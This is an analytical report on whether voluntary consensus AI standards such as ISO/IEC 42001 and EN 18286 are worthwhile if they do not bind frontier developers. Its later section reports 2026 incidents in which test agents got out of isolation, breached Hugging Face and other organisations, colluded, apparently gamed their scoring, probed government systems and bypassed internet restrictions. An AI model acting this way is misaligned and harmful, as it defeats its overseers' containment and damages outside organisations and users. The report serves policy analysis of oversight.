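# Whether AI standards are worth having if they do not bind the leading developers

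## What consensus standards are and which AI firms they could reach

A technical standard is a written set of rules or guidelines that many organisations can follow in the same way. Standards cover the dimensions of shipping containers, the gauge of railway track and how companies protect their data. Many come from standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), where experts and national delegations negotiate a text, vote on it and publish it for anyone to adopt. Adoption is usually voluntary. According to ISO, its joint committee with the IEC on artificial intelligence, known as SC 42, dates from 2017. The committee has since published more than thirty documents.

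Some advocates of AI standards concede that an ISO standard rarely changes what the leaders, or frontier developers, do. These are the few companies with the most capable models at any given time. The advocates still want standards because a standard sets a floor (a minimum level of safety practice) and may lift weaker firms up to it. Opponents answer that the gravest risks come from the leaders. Part of this dispute depends on how people write standards, how long that takes and why a firm would follow one.

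### How a standards body reaches agreement

ISO and IEC define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* adopts this definition rather than a wider one that would include rules from business consortia and open-source communities. This report uses "consensus standard" in the same narrow sense. Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, defines *consensus* (2013) as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important interest. This agreement need not be unanimous. A large group of firms can therefore hold up a standard by objecting persistently, which tends to push the wording towards what most participants already do or could easily start doing.

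ISO takes a text through six stages. The national standards bodies on the relevant committee have three months to vote on a proposal, and at least five must support it and nominate experts. A working group of experts, acting as individuals rather than national delegates, then writes drafts until it agrees on one. The parent committee comments and votes on that draft. All of ISO's member bodies then have three months to consider a draft International Standard, which passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. A final two-month ballot applies the same thresholds before publication.

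ISO offers its committees timetables of 18, 24 and 36 months, counted from the members' approval of the proposal. On the two longer timetables the last year or so goes to translation, balloting, comments and publication, so choosing 24 months over 36 mostly reduces the time for drafting. There are also quicker routes, and Standard Norge's *Opplæringstrinn II*, a set of training slides from the Norwegian standards body, puts the shortest at nine months, for a project that goes straight from an approved proposal to the draft International Standard.

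AI standards have not come close to that. AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a catalogue entry for the best-known of them, dates the pre-draft stage to August 2020 and publication to December 2023, almost forty months later. The committee's standard on AI risk management took four to five years, which Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum (an association of leading AI developers), called far too long in remarks published in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Committees typically revise a standard every five years, though they can start sooner, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). In June 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's public release, ISO listed an amendment extending the committee's 2022 vocabulary to generative AI as past its enquiry ballot but not yet published.

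In the autumn of 2026, a single procedural rulebook replaced the separate ISO and IEC supplements. *Newsletter No.10 (Q2 2026)* (2026) from ISO/IEC JTC 1, the information-technology committee to which SC 42 belongs, had given 5 October as the date of the change. The new rulebook removes inconsistencies between the two organisations, but it is unclear whether it will make standards arrive any sooner.

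The time and money the procedure requires also affect who takes part. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write, use or compete with AI standards, and heard that civil society groups, small and medium-sized firms and countries of the Global South were under-represented. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable in the process. The smaller firms whose practices a minimum standard should improve therefore have little part in writing it. Each country has one vote, but large technology companies can place experts on several national committees at once. Yet interviewees described OpenAI, a leading developer, as largely absent from the work. The interviews centred on standards for fairness in language models, so they are better evidence about the committees in general than about any particular safety standard.

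### Why a firm would adopt one

Firms adopt some standards without outside pressure, because their products fail without them. If two railways lay track of different gauges, a train cannot run from one to the other. Roberts and Ziosi, following the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, call these interconnectivity standards, though the more familiar word is interoperability. Firms also have a commercial reason to agree on them, since a compatible product can reach a larger market. The classic example is the protocols of the internet, which firms were so keen to agree on that they passed over ISO and backed a newer and quicker organisation, the Internet Engineering Task Force.

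Firms have no such incentive to adopt standards against harm to others. A factory that pollutes a river bears little of the damage itself, so a standard that limits the pollution costs the factory money and mostly benefits people downstream. Economists call such harms externalities. A firm adopts a standard of this kind when a regulator, a customer or its own reputation gives it a reason to. Most AI standards related to safety are of this kind. Chatbots from rival companies do not need to fit together as stretches of railway track do, and Roberts and Ziosi found comparatively little demand for interoperability standards in advanced AI outside the open-source community. They offer this as one reason why companies like OpenAI have put their effort into bodies that write standards-like documents more quickly.

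Large buyers can give firms a reason to adopt standards. In some industries a dominant retailer demands a certificate from every supplier, and the suppliers change how they work to keep the contract. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will happen as readily in AI, because organisations in every sector buy the same general-purpose models and no single buyer has much influence over the few firms that sell them. Buyers can probably put more pressure on firms further down the supply chain. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, describes AI products as made jointly by data providers, model developers, firms that adapt a model to a task and deployers, meaning organisations that use a model someone else made or build products on it. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool from a small supplier has bargaining power over that supplier that it lacks over the developer of the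 underlying model.

### Management systems and certificates

ISO/IEC 42001 is the AI standard that firms mention most often, and IEC (2023) describes it as the first management-system standard for AI. A management-system standard sets out how an organisation must run its processes, such as who is responsible for what, how staff identify and record risks, how often managers review the results and what they do when something goes wrong, but not how safe the product must be. A container standard, by comparison, gives dimensions and loads that an inspector can measure on the container. ISO/IEC 42001 gives no comparable figure for a language model, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers, so two firms could both meet it even if one firm's model were much less safe than the other's.

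Because the requirements concern an organisation's conduct, an outside auditor can check them. In certification, an outside body confirms that an organisation or product meets a standard, and SC 42 has published separate requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. Certifying the organisation also avoids a problem with certifying models, which developers change constantly. Several of the people Roberts and Ziosi interviewed thought that a model's certificate might lose its value soon after it was issued. However, a certificate for the organisation covers the firm's procedures and does not show whether a given model can, say, help someone break into a computer network.

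Two other SC 42 documents can inform such a system, but a firm cannot pass or fail them. ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, defines basic AI concepts and terms. ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, gives guidance on managing AI risk, an area where Meserole thought the committee was too slow. ISO's June 2026 list showed all three texts as in force and a guide to implementing ISO/IEC 42001 as still at an early stage of drafting. Readers generally have to pay for the published standards.

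The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) often appears beside these documents, and firms use it for similar purposes. It is not a consensus standard in the strict sense, because a government agency wrote it and no committee of national bodies voted on it. NIST published it in January 2023 as voluntary guidance, arranged under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST also contributes to consensus standards through a pilot called "zero drafts", in which it collects comments on preliminary texts from a broad range of people and passes the result to the standards committees, partly to save them time.

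Committees take years to write consensus standards and rarely revise them, so Roberts and Ziosi recommend that ISO and its peers keep to what they call trailing-edge issues, on which practice has settled, and write about processes at a fairly high level. Business consortia and government AI safety institutes would handle leading-edge work, such as methods for testing a new model for dangerous abilities, because they move faster and employ people who do the testing. This division of labour is sensible, but it partly supports the critics of standards, because a standard limited to settled practice will usually describe less than the most careful developers already do.

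### How a voluntary text gains legal force

Legislators can refer to a voluntary standard in a law, either to make it mandatory or to recognise it as a way of meeting a legal obligation. This is common because it spares regulators from writing technical rules themselves. A World Trade Organization agreement also encourages it by asking countries to base technical regulations on international standards where these exist, with broad exceptions.

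The European Union uses a milder method for its AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards that match parts of the law. If the Commission accepts a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. Authorities then presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding legal requirement. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research arm, calls this a presumption of conformity. A provider may comply in another way, but must then show that its method is good enough.

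The European Commission requested standards for the AI Act in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. By the end of November 2026, one was in place. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission had cited EN 18286, on quality management systems, as the first harmonised standard for the Act, which means that providers who follow it are presumed to comply with Article 17. According to Digital Policy Alert, it became applicable on 14 October 2026. Legislators had already postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 where AI is a safety component of a regulated product. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains the postponement as a way to allow time for the standards.

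CEN and CENELEC also adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in 2026, and iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026) lists the Slovenian edition, which came out in May. That adoption alone brought no presumption of conformity, since EN 18286 was the first text to receive a reference under the Act. Firms use ISO/IEC 42001 to manage AI responsibly as they pursue their own objectives, whereas EN 18286 is meant to satisfy a regulator.

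EN 18286 is mainly for organisations that place high-risk AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a summary by the EU-funded project StandICT.eu. High-risk uses include recruitment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The EU AI Act deals separately with general-purpose models, which leading developers sell to others, and European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) notes that it regulates these by their capabilities. So EN 18286 is aimed more at a small company that builds a recruitment tool on a general-purpose model than at a leading developer that only supplies the model. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU AI standards more transparent, as European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)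 records.

### Two scales for sorting firms

Phrases such as "weaker firms" and "the top companies" blur two separate things. One is capability, meaning how powerful a firm's models are. Leaders have the most powerful models. Fast followers match them months later, and some release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Smaller developers have less powerful models, and a deployer may have no model of its own.

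AI firms also differ in their safety practice, meaning what they do to find and prevent harm. This includes whether a firm tests a model for dangerous abilities before release, how it guards the model against theft, whether it records incidents, and what it does when a test goes badly. A laggard is a firm whose safety practice falls below what is common among its peers, however capable its models are.

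A firm's AI capability does not determine how carefully it manages risk. A bank that runs a customer-service chatbot on another company's model has almost no AI capability of its own, but it has been audited for decades and may control the chatbot strictly. A fast follower could reproduce a leader's model within months and skip most of the leader's testing. A leader could publish a frontier safety framework (its own policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them) and still be a laggard in safety practice because it hurried the tests to meet a launch date.

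Public benchmarks make it fairly easy to place firms on the capability scale, but safety practice is much harder to see from outside. Roberts and Ziosi point out that no public dataset records which organisations have adopted which standards, and the available signs are easy to misread. They cite Anthropic as a user of ISO/IEC 42001, which is evidence that it has certain processes but little evidence of how thoroughly it tests a given model. Similarly, OpenAI's absence from the committees doesn't show whether its testing is good or bad.

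A consensus standard can change only a firm's safety practices, but in principle it could do so at any level of capability. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations of every size and type that provide or use AI, so both a bank and the developer of the bank's model could adopt it. The value of a minimum standard therefore depends on how capable the AI systems are at the firms with the weakest safety practices. If those firms are mostly deployers and small developers, the standard would reduce the harms they can cause, though critics dispute whether those harms are grave enough to matter. If they include some of the leading developers, a standard that those developers actually met would improve practice at the very firms the critics worry about. However, leading developers have the least reason to fear losing a customer over a missing certificate.

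## The argument that standards help by lifting weaker firms

Advocates who accept that leading AI developers can ignore consensus standards expect the standards to improve practices at other firms. In their view, a committee writes down what careful developers already do, and firms that do less then copy it. This argument took shape between 2019 and 2022 and developed from a more ambitious one.

### From rules for rivals to a floor

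Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, wanted states and rival laboratories to agree on rules that would help them trust one another, so that competition would not push them into neglecting safety. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which published his report, called these "ground rules" for competition in developing advanced AI. The plan needed the leading developers, but Cihon noted that most were absent from the committees. Only Google and Microsoft sat on the US committee that feeds into SC 42, and no leading AI organisation sat on its British equivalent.

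Cihon also had weaker laboratories in mind. Citing a 2017 survey by the researcher Seth Baum, he observed that numerous laboratories had ambitions to build advanced AI and "no focus on safety". The best safety practices of the time were tentative and incomplete, but he thought them better than none. He proposed starting with a checklist on which researchers would record, before a project began, exactly what the system should do, how they had made it robust and how they would check on it. Later standards could define high-risk projects, list the practices for each level of risk and set rules for certification. A laboratory that had never considered safety would gain far more from such a checklist than one whose staff had invented the practices.

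Cihon's precedent was ISO 14001, a management-system standard for reducing a firm's environmental damage. Firms held more than 360,000 certificates in 171 countries in 2017, although certification could cost more than $100,000 per facility. Drawing on a book by the political scientists Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski, he credited the standard with spreading sustainable practices to "middle-tier firms", which do not market themselves on their environmental record. He wrote that ISO 14001 had clearly not solved the larger environmental problems and that standards would not be a complete solution for AI either. The number of certificates does not show how much the certified firms changed.

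In a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, the AI governance researchers O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung renewed the call for developers at the frontier to adopt the best available safety measures, by legal mandate if necessary. They expected legislators to take many of those measures from existing standards, so standards would reach the leaders through the law. But they thought a standard could be useful even without "hard law", because outsiders could use it as a normative "floor" for judging developers. This applied especially to developers who help write the standard, presumably because a firm can hardly call a rule unreasonable after agreeing to it. Small firms seldom take part, so this pressure would fall mainly on large companies.

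In a comment beneath the essay, Cihon stressed that standards are limited because "it's difficult for them to influence the vanguard". He wrote that they are most useful for passing best practices from the vanguard to everyone else, "thus raising the safety floor". He saw this as an obvious but not insurmountable difficulty for using standards in alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. He suggested that a new standards organisation made up of people concerned about alignment might do better, and that a recurring survey of safety experts could identify which practices were mature enough to standardise.

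### The argument step by step

These claims fit together into an argument with six premises.

1. Some AI firms take less care over safety than is common among their peers. (Empirical.)
2. These firms cause harm, or could cause harm, that common practice would prevent. (Empirical.)
3. Standards bodies can find out what common practice is and describe it clearly enough for other firms to follow. (Empirical.)
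4. Once the standard exists, some firms that would not otherwise have improved will adopt it. (Empirical.)
5. Firms that adopt it change what they do as well as what they document. (Empirical.)
6. The harm this prevents is worth the cost of the standard, even if the leaders carry on as before. (Partly empirical and partly a judgement about which harms matter most.)

Conclusion: AI standards are worth writing even if they do not change what the leading developers do.

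None of the premises requires the leading developers to change their behavior, so advocates can accept that the leaders ignore standards and still keep their conclusion. Critics mostly dispute the claim that the benefit justifies the standards, arguing that the gravest risks come from the leaders.

The claim about adoption assumes more than it appears to. A careful firm may seek a certificate simply to advertise what it already does. If most adopters are like that, the number of certificates will rise without the weak firms improving.

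A committee may also have difficulty learning what careful developers do. Several leading developers publish their safety policies, but much of the detail stays inside the companies. If the leaders stay away, the committee may describe the practices of the firms that did attend, and the resulting minimum standard could be lower than advocates have in mind.

Setting standards also takes time from people who could be doing other safety work. O'Keefe and colleagues call it time-consuming and expensive, accept that the benefits may not always justify it, and warn safety researchers not to give up their time lightly. Cihon agrees, and suggests that developers hire dedicated staff to follow the committees and consult researchers only when necessary. A company like Google can afford such staff more easily than a start-up can.

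### How a written standard could change a careless firm

Without a standard, a firm that wants to improve has to find out what others do, often from documents that use different terms and leave out details, then choose among the methods and experiment until one works. A standard saves much of this effort, which O'Keefe and colleagues call "discovery and tinkering". The saving should matter most to small firms. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) points out that large firms can employ AI specialists or pay consultants, whereas small and medium-sized firms are much less likely to have the resources to work out best practice alone. But a single standard often costs hundreds of dollars to buy and, judging by the ISO 14001 figures, certification can cost far more.

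A shared standard also makes expertise easier to hire. Someone who has learned to apply it at one firm can apply it at the next, consultants can sell the same service to many clients, and auditors can check different firms against the same requirements. O'Keefe and colleagues expect such specialists to gather around any consistent standard. But few people will train for a standard that hardly anybody uses, so the first adopters get less help than later ones.

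Some firms will not improve however cheap it becomes, and for them the argument relies on gatekeepers. A gatekeeper is a buyer, insurer, regulator or industry body that can deny a firm something it needs unless it meets a standard. Cihon gives the example of the US Department of Defense, where a project manager can name a standard in the request for bids, write it into the contract and later use it to judge whether the supplier has done the work properly. A supplier that wants the contract has to learn the standard. Large companies can make the same demand of their contractors, and insurers can charge lower premiums to firms that comply. These gatekeepers can use the standard instead of writing their own safety requirements.

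Courts can use a standard in a similar way. If someone injured by an AI system sues for negligence, the court has to decide whether the firm took reasonable care. Mueller and Yoo explain that following a widely accepted standard can be evidence of reasonable care, though not conclusive evidence. By the same reasoning, a firm that ignored the standard would find it harder to show that it had taken reasonable care. In 2022 O'Keefe and colleagues reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had repeatedly implied that following best practices and independent standards might help a firm show that it complied with the law. The agency can also pursue firms that falsely claim to follow a standard.

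US antitrust law affects whether rivals will write the standard. Competitors who agree on how to run their businesses risk an antitrust case, even if their purpose is safety. O'Keefe and colleagues note that US law gives special protection to genuine standard-setting, which makes it a less risky way for laboratories to work together on safety. They warn that laboratories sharing practices informally would still have to be careful. The protection may help weaker firms, though only indirectly, by making leading developers more willing to contribute the knowledge that those firms would copy.

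Finally, a legislature can give a standard legal force. In the United States, industry experts often settle on a practice informally, a private standards body turns it into a standard, and a law or regulation then refers to it. In the European Union the law tends to come first, as it did with the AI Act. In either case, the law now binds a firm that ignored its customers and insurers. The effect can cross borders, since a multinational company that must comply in one large market may find it simplest to comply everywhere. It then has a reason to lobby other governments for the same rule, so that local rivals bear the same cost. Cihon cites DuPont, which lobbied for a global ban on ozone-depleting chemicals after the United States had regulated them.

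All these mechanisms might produce paperwork without changing conduct. Cihon answers that repetition turns a procedure into a habit. He imagines a software package that prompts a researcher about safety risks and how she will reduce them before she can train a model, whatever her employer's attitude. O'Keefe and colleagues are more worried about box-ticking. They want standards to require extensive, good-faith efforts to find and fix safety problems, and to forbid an organisation from concluding that its systems are safe merely because it has completed a checklist.

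Cihon also identified a limit that weakens his case. The further a practice is from anything people buy and sell, he argued, the harder it is to give firms an incentive to standardise it. A customer can demand a certificate for a finished product, but nobody is buying anything while a laboratory trains an experimental model. He concluded that a safety standard for basic research was unlikely to develop without a concerted effort by AI researchers. The laboratories he wanted standards to reach, those with advanced ambitions and no interest in safety, are thus among the hardest for gatekeepers to influence, while deployers and small suppliers are easier.

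### Why advocates do not leave the task to competition

Good practice might also spread without a standards committee. Anthropic, a leading developer, describes a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can build leading models while giving priority to safety, and its rivals feel pressure to do the same.

Adler (2025), in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI*, accepts that competition fixes some faults. When customers complain about an unreliable model, its developer hurries to fix it, and a rival with the same fault has to keep up. But pressure on developers in general does not ensure that every developer adopts safe enough practices. Adler calls this the "adoption problem", and his example is the frontier safety framework. Anthropic often cites its own framework as a success for the race to the top, but Meta did not publish one until 17 months later. Adler therefore wants to combine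 competition with "lifting up the floor" through minimum safety practices.

The example is better evidence that a floor is needed than that a voluntary one would work. Meta could easily afford specialists, and it could read Anthropic's framework for free throughout those 17 months. A cheaper or clearer text would probably not have changed much at Meta, but a law or a demanding customer might have. Adler thinks that developers of frontier AI need regulation as well as competition. The dates also show only when each company published a policy, and Meta may have tested its models for dangerous capabilities before it had one.

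### Settled matters for committees, newer ones for faster bodies

A standard can spread good practice only if a committee can agree on what good practice is. The 50 interviews by Roberts and Ziosi are useful evidence on this. They deliberately included people from outside the standards bodies, because members have an interest in their own body's work. One interviewee remarked that to some members everything looks like "a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO".

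Roberts and Ziosi studied fairness in language models, which their interviewees thought international standards could improve to some extent. They group the obstacles the interviewees described into adoption, values, participation and speed. Few firms had adopted any international AI standard other than ISO/IEC 42001. One reason was that consortia and government institutes publish documents covering much of the same ground, often more quickly and in closer collaboration with developers. Interviewees felt overwhelmed by the choice. For a small firm with no compliance staff, choosing a document could be a burden, which would cancel some of the saving that a common text is supposed to bring.

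Disagreements about values were harder to resolve. Under a US rule of thumb, a hiring process may be discriminatory if it selects people from a protected group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the group selected most often. One interviewee said that British equality law would make it illegal to deploy a system built to a standard that followed this rule. Committees work by technical argument, which cannot settle which country's idea of fairness is right.

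The committees' attempts to include more people had slowed the work. Newcomers who could not attend regularly sometimes reopened questions that the others had nearly settled. The technology caused further delay, because much of the established work on bias concerns systems that sort cases into categories, such as accepting or rejecting a job applicant. It is much less clear what to count in the open-ended text that a language model produces.

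Roberts and Ziosi favour the division of labour between general standards for trailing-edge matters and detailed specifications for the leading edge. They considered replacing the traditional bodies with newer ones, as happened with internet standards, but decided against it because firms have weaker incentives to agree on safety than on compatibility, and bodies like ISO already have certification schemes and close links with governments. They also did not want to rely on ISO's quicker procedures, which could weaken the search for consensus and would still be slower than a consortium.

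In practice, standards and benchmarks would have to work together. A standard might require a developer to test its model, and a benchmark from MLCommons, an engineering consortium, might supply the test. MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and civil society groups, have formal liaisons with the ISO/IEC committees, but the committees' relations with government AI safety institutes have appeared weak so far.

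This division suits the floor-raising argument fairly well. Weak firms mostly need to learn what others already know, and they can learn it from a standard that covers settled practice. Such a standard would be much less useful to a fast follower whose model had just acquired a dangerous ability, because the relevant tests would be leading-edge work that the standard did not cover, and the firm would have to find them elsewhere.

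Roberts and Ziosi say that their case study was not designed to represent AI standards in general, and it could make safety practices look harder or easier to standardise than they are. Countries probably disagree more about fairness than about whether a firm should record incidents or protect its models from theft, so committees may find some safety practices easier to standardise. But researchers have worked on algorithmic bias for decades, while methods for testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon are much newer.

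### Standards as a second-best form of governance

Mueller and Yoo, legal scholars at the University of Pennsylvania, argue that private consensus standards are better than government regulation, though both are imperfect. An ideal system for governing AI would be democratically accountable, technically expert, quick to adapt and cheap to enforce. These aims conflict, since public consultation takes time and detailed rules soon go out of date. Mueller and Yoo cite the economist Harold Demsetz's warning against the "nirvana" fallacy, the mistake of rejecting an arrangement because it falls short of an unattainable ideal. They therefore compare standards with government regulation as it actually works.

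Much of Mueller and Yoo's case concerns speed. They think that people who build AI systems would notice changes in the technology sooner than regulators do. European officials spent more than a year drafting the AI Act on the assumption that each system would have a particular use, and had to rework the draft after ChatGPT was released. California's legislature passed a safety bill, SB 1047, that would have applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The governor vetoed it, and a few months later the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched advanced Western models with considerably less training. Several commentators remarked that the threshold would have been obsolete before it took effect.

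This is more convincing for consortia than for the traditional bodies. The EU adopted its reworked Act while SC 42's amendment on generative AI was still unfinished. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that standards bodies recreate some of the delays of government to be fair to participants. They also warn against standardising too early. In the 1980s ISO tried to plan a complete set of network standards, with the support of many governments, and produced a design more complex than anyone needed. The Internet Engineering Task Force judged proposals by whether they worked in real networks, and its standards prevailed. A committee writing AI safety rules could make the same mistake as ISO, and firms that followed its rules would then have only the illusion of safety.

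The main weakness of voluntary standards is that firms can decline to follow them. Mueller and Yoo admit that a standard against algorithmic bias, for instance, might cost a company money and bring it no immediate benefit. They reply that firms may adopt strict standards to avoid public criticism or to head off stricter regulation, and they advise governments to keep the threat of regulation credible. Their alternative to regulation therefore depends partly on firms believing that governments could regulate them.

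Threats of this kind work best on companies that the public and politicians are watching. A little-known small deployer has less reason to worry about a scandal or a new law prompted by its conduct. But it must still obey existing laws on discrimination and negligence, and here Mueller and Yoo's argument applies to weak firms more directly. A small company can't easily work out what a general duty of reasonable care requires it to do with an AI system, and it may give up on using one because it cannot predict the legal risk. A standard would give it specific steps to follow. Mueller and Yoo recognise that a large firm could also influence the drafting to raise its smaller rivals' costs, in which case the standard would harm some of the firms it was supposed to help.

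## The reply that the leading developers set the risk

Critics can accept nearly all of this, including that a standard may well persuade a small software supplier to test its products and record their faults. They object that the greatest danger lies with the few companies that build the most capable models, and that better practice at every other firm does nothing to reduce that danger.

How much a standard that binds only weak firms reduces total harm depends on how likely the leaders are to cause a disaster, as some invented figures show. Suppose weak firms cause 1,000 small harms a year and the standard would prevent 300 of them. Suppose also that in any year there is a 1 in 100 chance that a leader's model causes a disaster as bad as a million small harms. The expected harm from the leaders then equals 10,000 small harms a year, and the standard cuts the total from 11,000 to 10,700,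 or by less than 3%. If the chance of disaster is only 1 in 10,000, the expected harm from the leaders is 100, and the same standard cuts the total by more than a quarter.

The standard prevents the same 300 harms in both cases, so critics need a further reason to say that nobody should write it. One reason is that the experts who work on it could work on the larger danger instead. In the example with the higher probability, an expert group that could lower the chance of disaster from 1 in 100 to 0.97 in 100 would do as much good as the standard. Critics also fear that a weak standard would make the leading developers look safer than they are.

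### New abilities appear first inside a few companies

The most capable models exist for some time before anyone outside the company can use them. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough to lead to an emergency review group. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that three days later the White House repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

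The discovery may never harm anyone. But outsiders learned of it from Anthropic, and no customer or deployer had the models that made it, so a standard that improved practice at every deployer would have made no difference.

A company can also create risk by using a model internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested on the same day that Congress consider requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Customers and insurers mostly care about what a firm sells, so they are unlikely to ask about this internal use. Axios had reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely. Amodei confirmed some of this reporting, and said that Anthropic had pushed back its releases and delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks. (Pre-training is the long first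 phase, in which a model learns from a very large body of text.) Withholding a model stops customers from misusing it, but the company's own staff and software may keep using it.

Much of this evidence comes from companies that benefit when people believe their models are powerful. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed the idea that AI could destroy humanity as "not grounded on science". Huang has a commercial interest too, since Nvidia sells the chips. But the critics' argument could hold even if he is right about extinction, because it requires only that the leaders' models can do serious damage that other firms' models cannot yet do. The encryption result is some evidence of that.

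### The leaders' own methods are unproven

Advocates of a floor assume that careful developers have practices worth copying. That is clearly true for ordinary software faults, but the developers themselves express doubt about the most capable models. In a memo on 30 November, OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman warned that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They wanted laboratories to agree on limits and to prove their safeguards before crossing each one.

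A proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, shows which part of such an agreement is hard to write down. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that he wants developers to use perplexity as a common measure of capability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If a text has N tokens and the model gave the i-th one a probability of pᵢ before seeing it, the perplexity is

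exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ ).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would score 4, and one that gave each a probability of one half would score 2, so a lower score is better. A committee could standardise this measure fairly quickly if it also fixed the text and the way of dividing it into tokens.

But perplexity measures ability, and two models with the same score could behave very differently when given access to a computer network. Pachocki wants developers to stay within the limits until their "ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone". To standardise that milestone, developers would have to agree on a test of how well they understand a model, and researchers have no generally accepted test. A committee could require every developer to have a process for monitoring its models, but it couldn't specify monitoring that is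 known to work.

A standard copied from the leaders could therefore be too low for the leaders' own models. It might require tests for dangerous abilities, an isolated place to run them and a policy on what to do with the results. A developer could meet all of these requirements and still lose control of a model during a test. If courts treat compliance with an accepted standard as evidence of reasonable care, as Mueller and Yoo explain, the developer could then defend itself by citing a standard that nobody had designed for that danger.

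Consensus standards also take years to write, so a committee that began copying the leading developers' methods today could finish after those developers had abandoned them.

### Agents that left their tests in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 gave critics evidence for this argument. They involved agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks and can use tools such as a web browser.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible, and it published *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) the following month. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its own investigation that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated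 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test would score them.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including one used only internally, had broken into three real organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes the breaches to misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. Anthropic disclosed another hacking incident in September.

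OpenAI also disclosed in September that its agents had probed US government websites. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* reports that agents spent months probing government databases, including Australia's national healthcare system, and separately posted users' images on public sites without the company's knowledge. AI Central is a commentary blog hostile to the companies, so its details deserve more caution than the companies' own admissions. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got round restrictions on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause tool use by its most capable models in training and testing. It had already tightened its controls in response to the July attack.

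OpenAI and Anthropic had both published frontier safety frameworks before the incidents, and both employed some of the most experienced people in the field. The incidents are therefore good evidence that a published policy and skilled staff don't guarantee that a company can contain its agents. They also support the claim that harm can begin before release, because models under test broke into Hugging Face and the three other organisations.

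The incidents are poor evidence about how the leading developers compare with other firms. The leaders run more tests of this kind, and they have staff and outside investigators who look for failures. Even so, Anthropic did not disclose its April breaches until the end of July. A smaller company with little monitoring might never discover that its agents had entered someone else's system, and if it did, fewer journalists would be asking about it. Such companies may report no incidents because their models are less capable, because they test them less, or because they fail to notice.

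Some US politicians want to improve the evidence. The *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November, plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build new models. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating disclosure and containment at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, and California had sued OpenAI, partly over the Hugging Face attack.

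### Attempts to set standards at the top

If the danger comes from the leading developers, one response is to write standards for them. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed this in July 2026. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes his plan for a US-led body that would examine frontier models before release and slow the industry if necessary. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees US brokerage firms. Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need first-rate researchers and enough computing power for large-scale tests.

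The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House in early August to clear up confusion about the regulation of frontier models. The White House also drafted an executive order, but it stalled. By one account, Huang and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government took further action.

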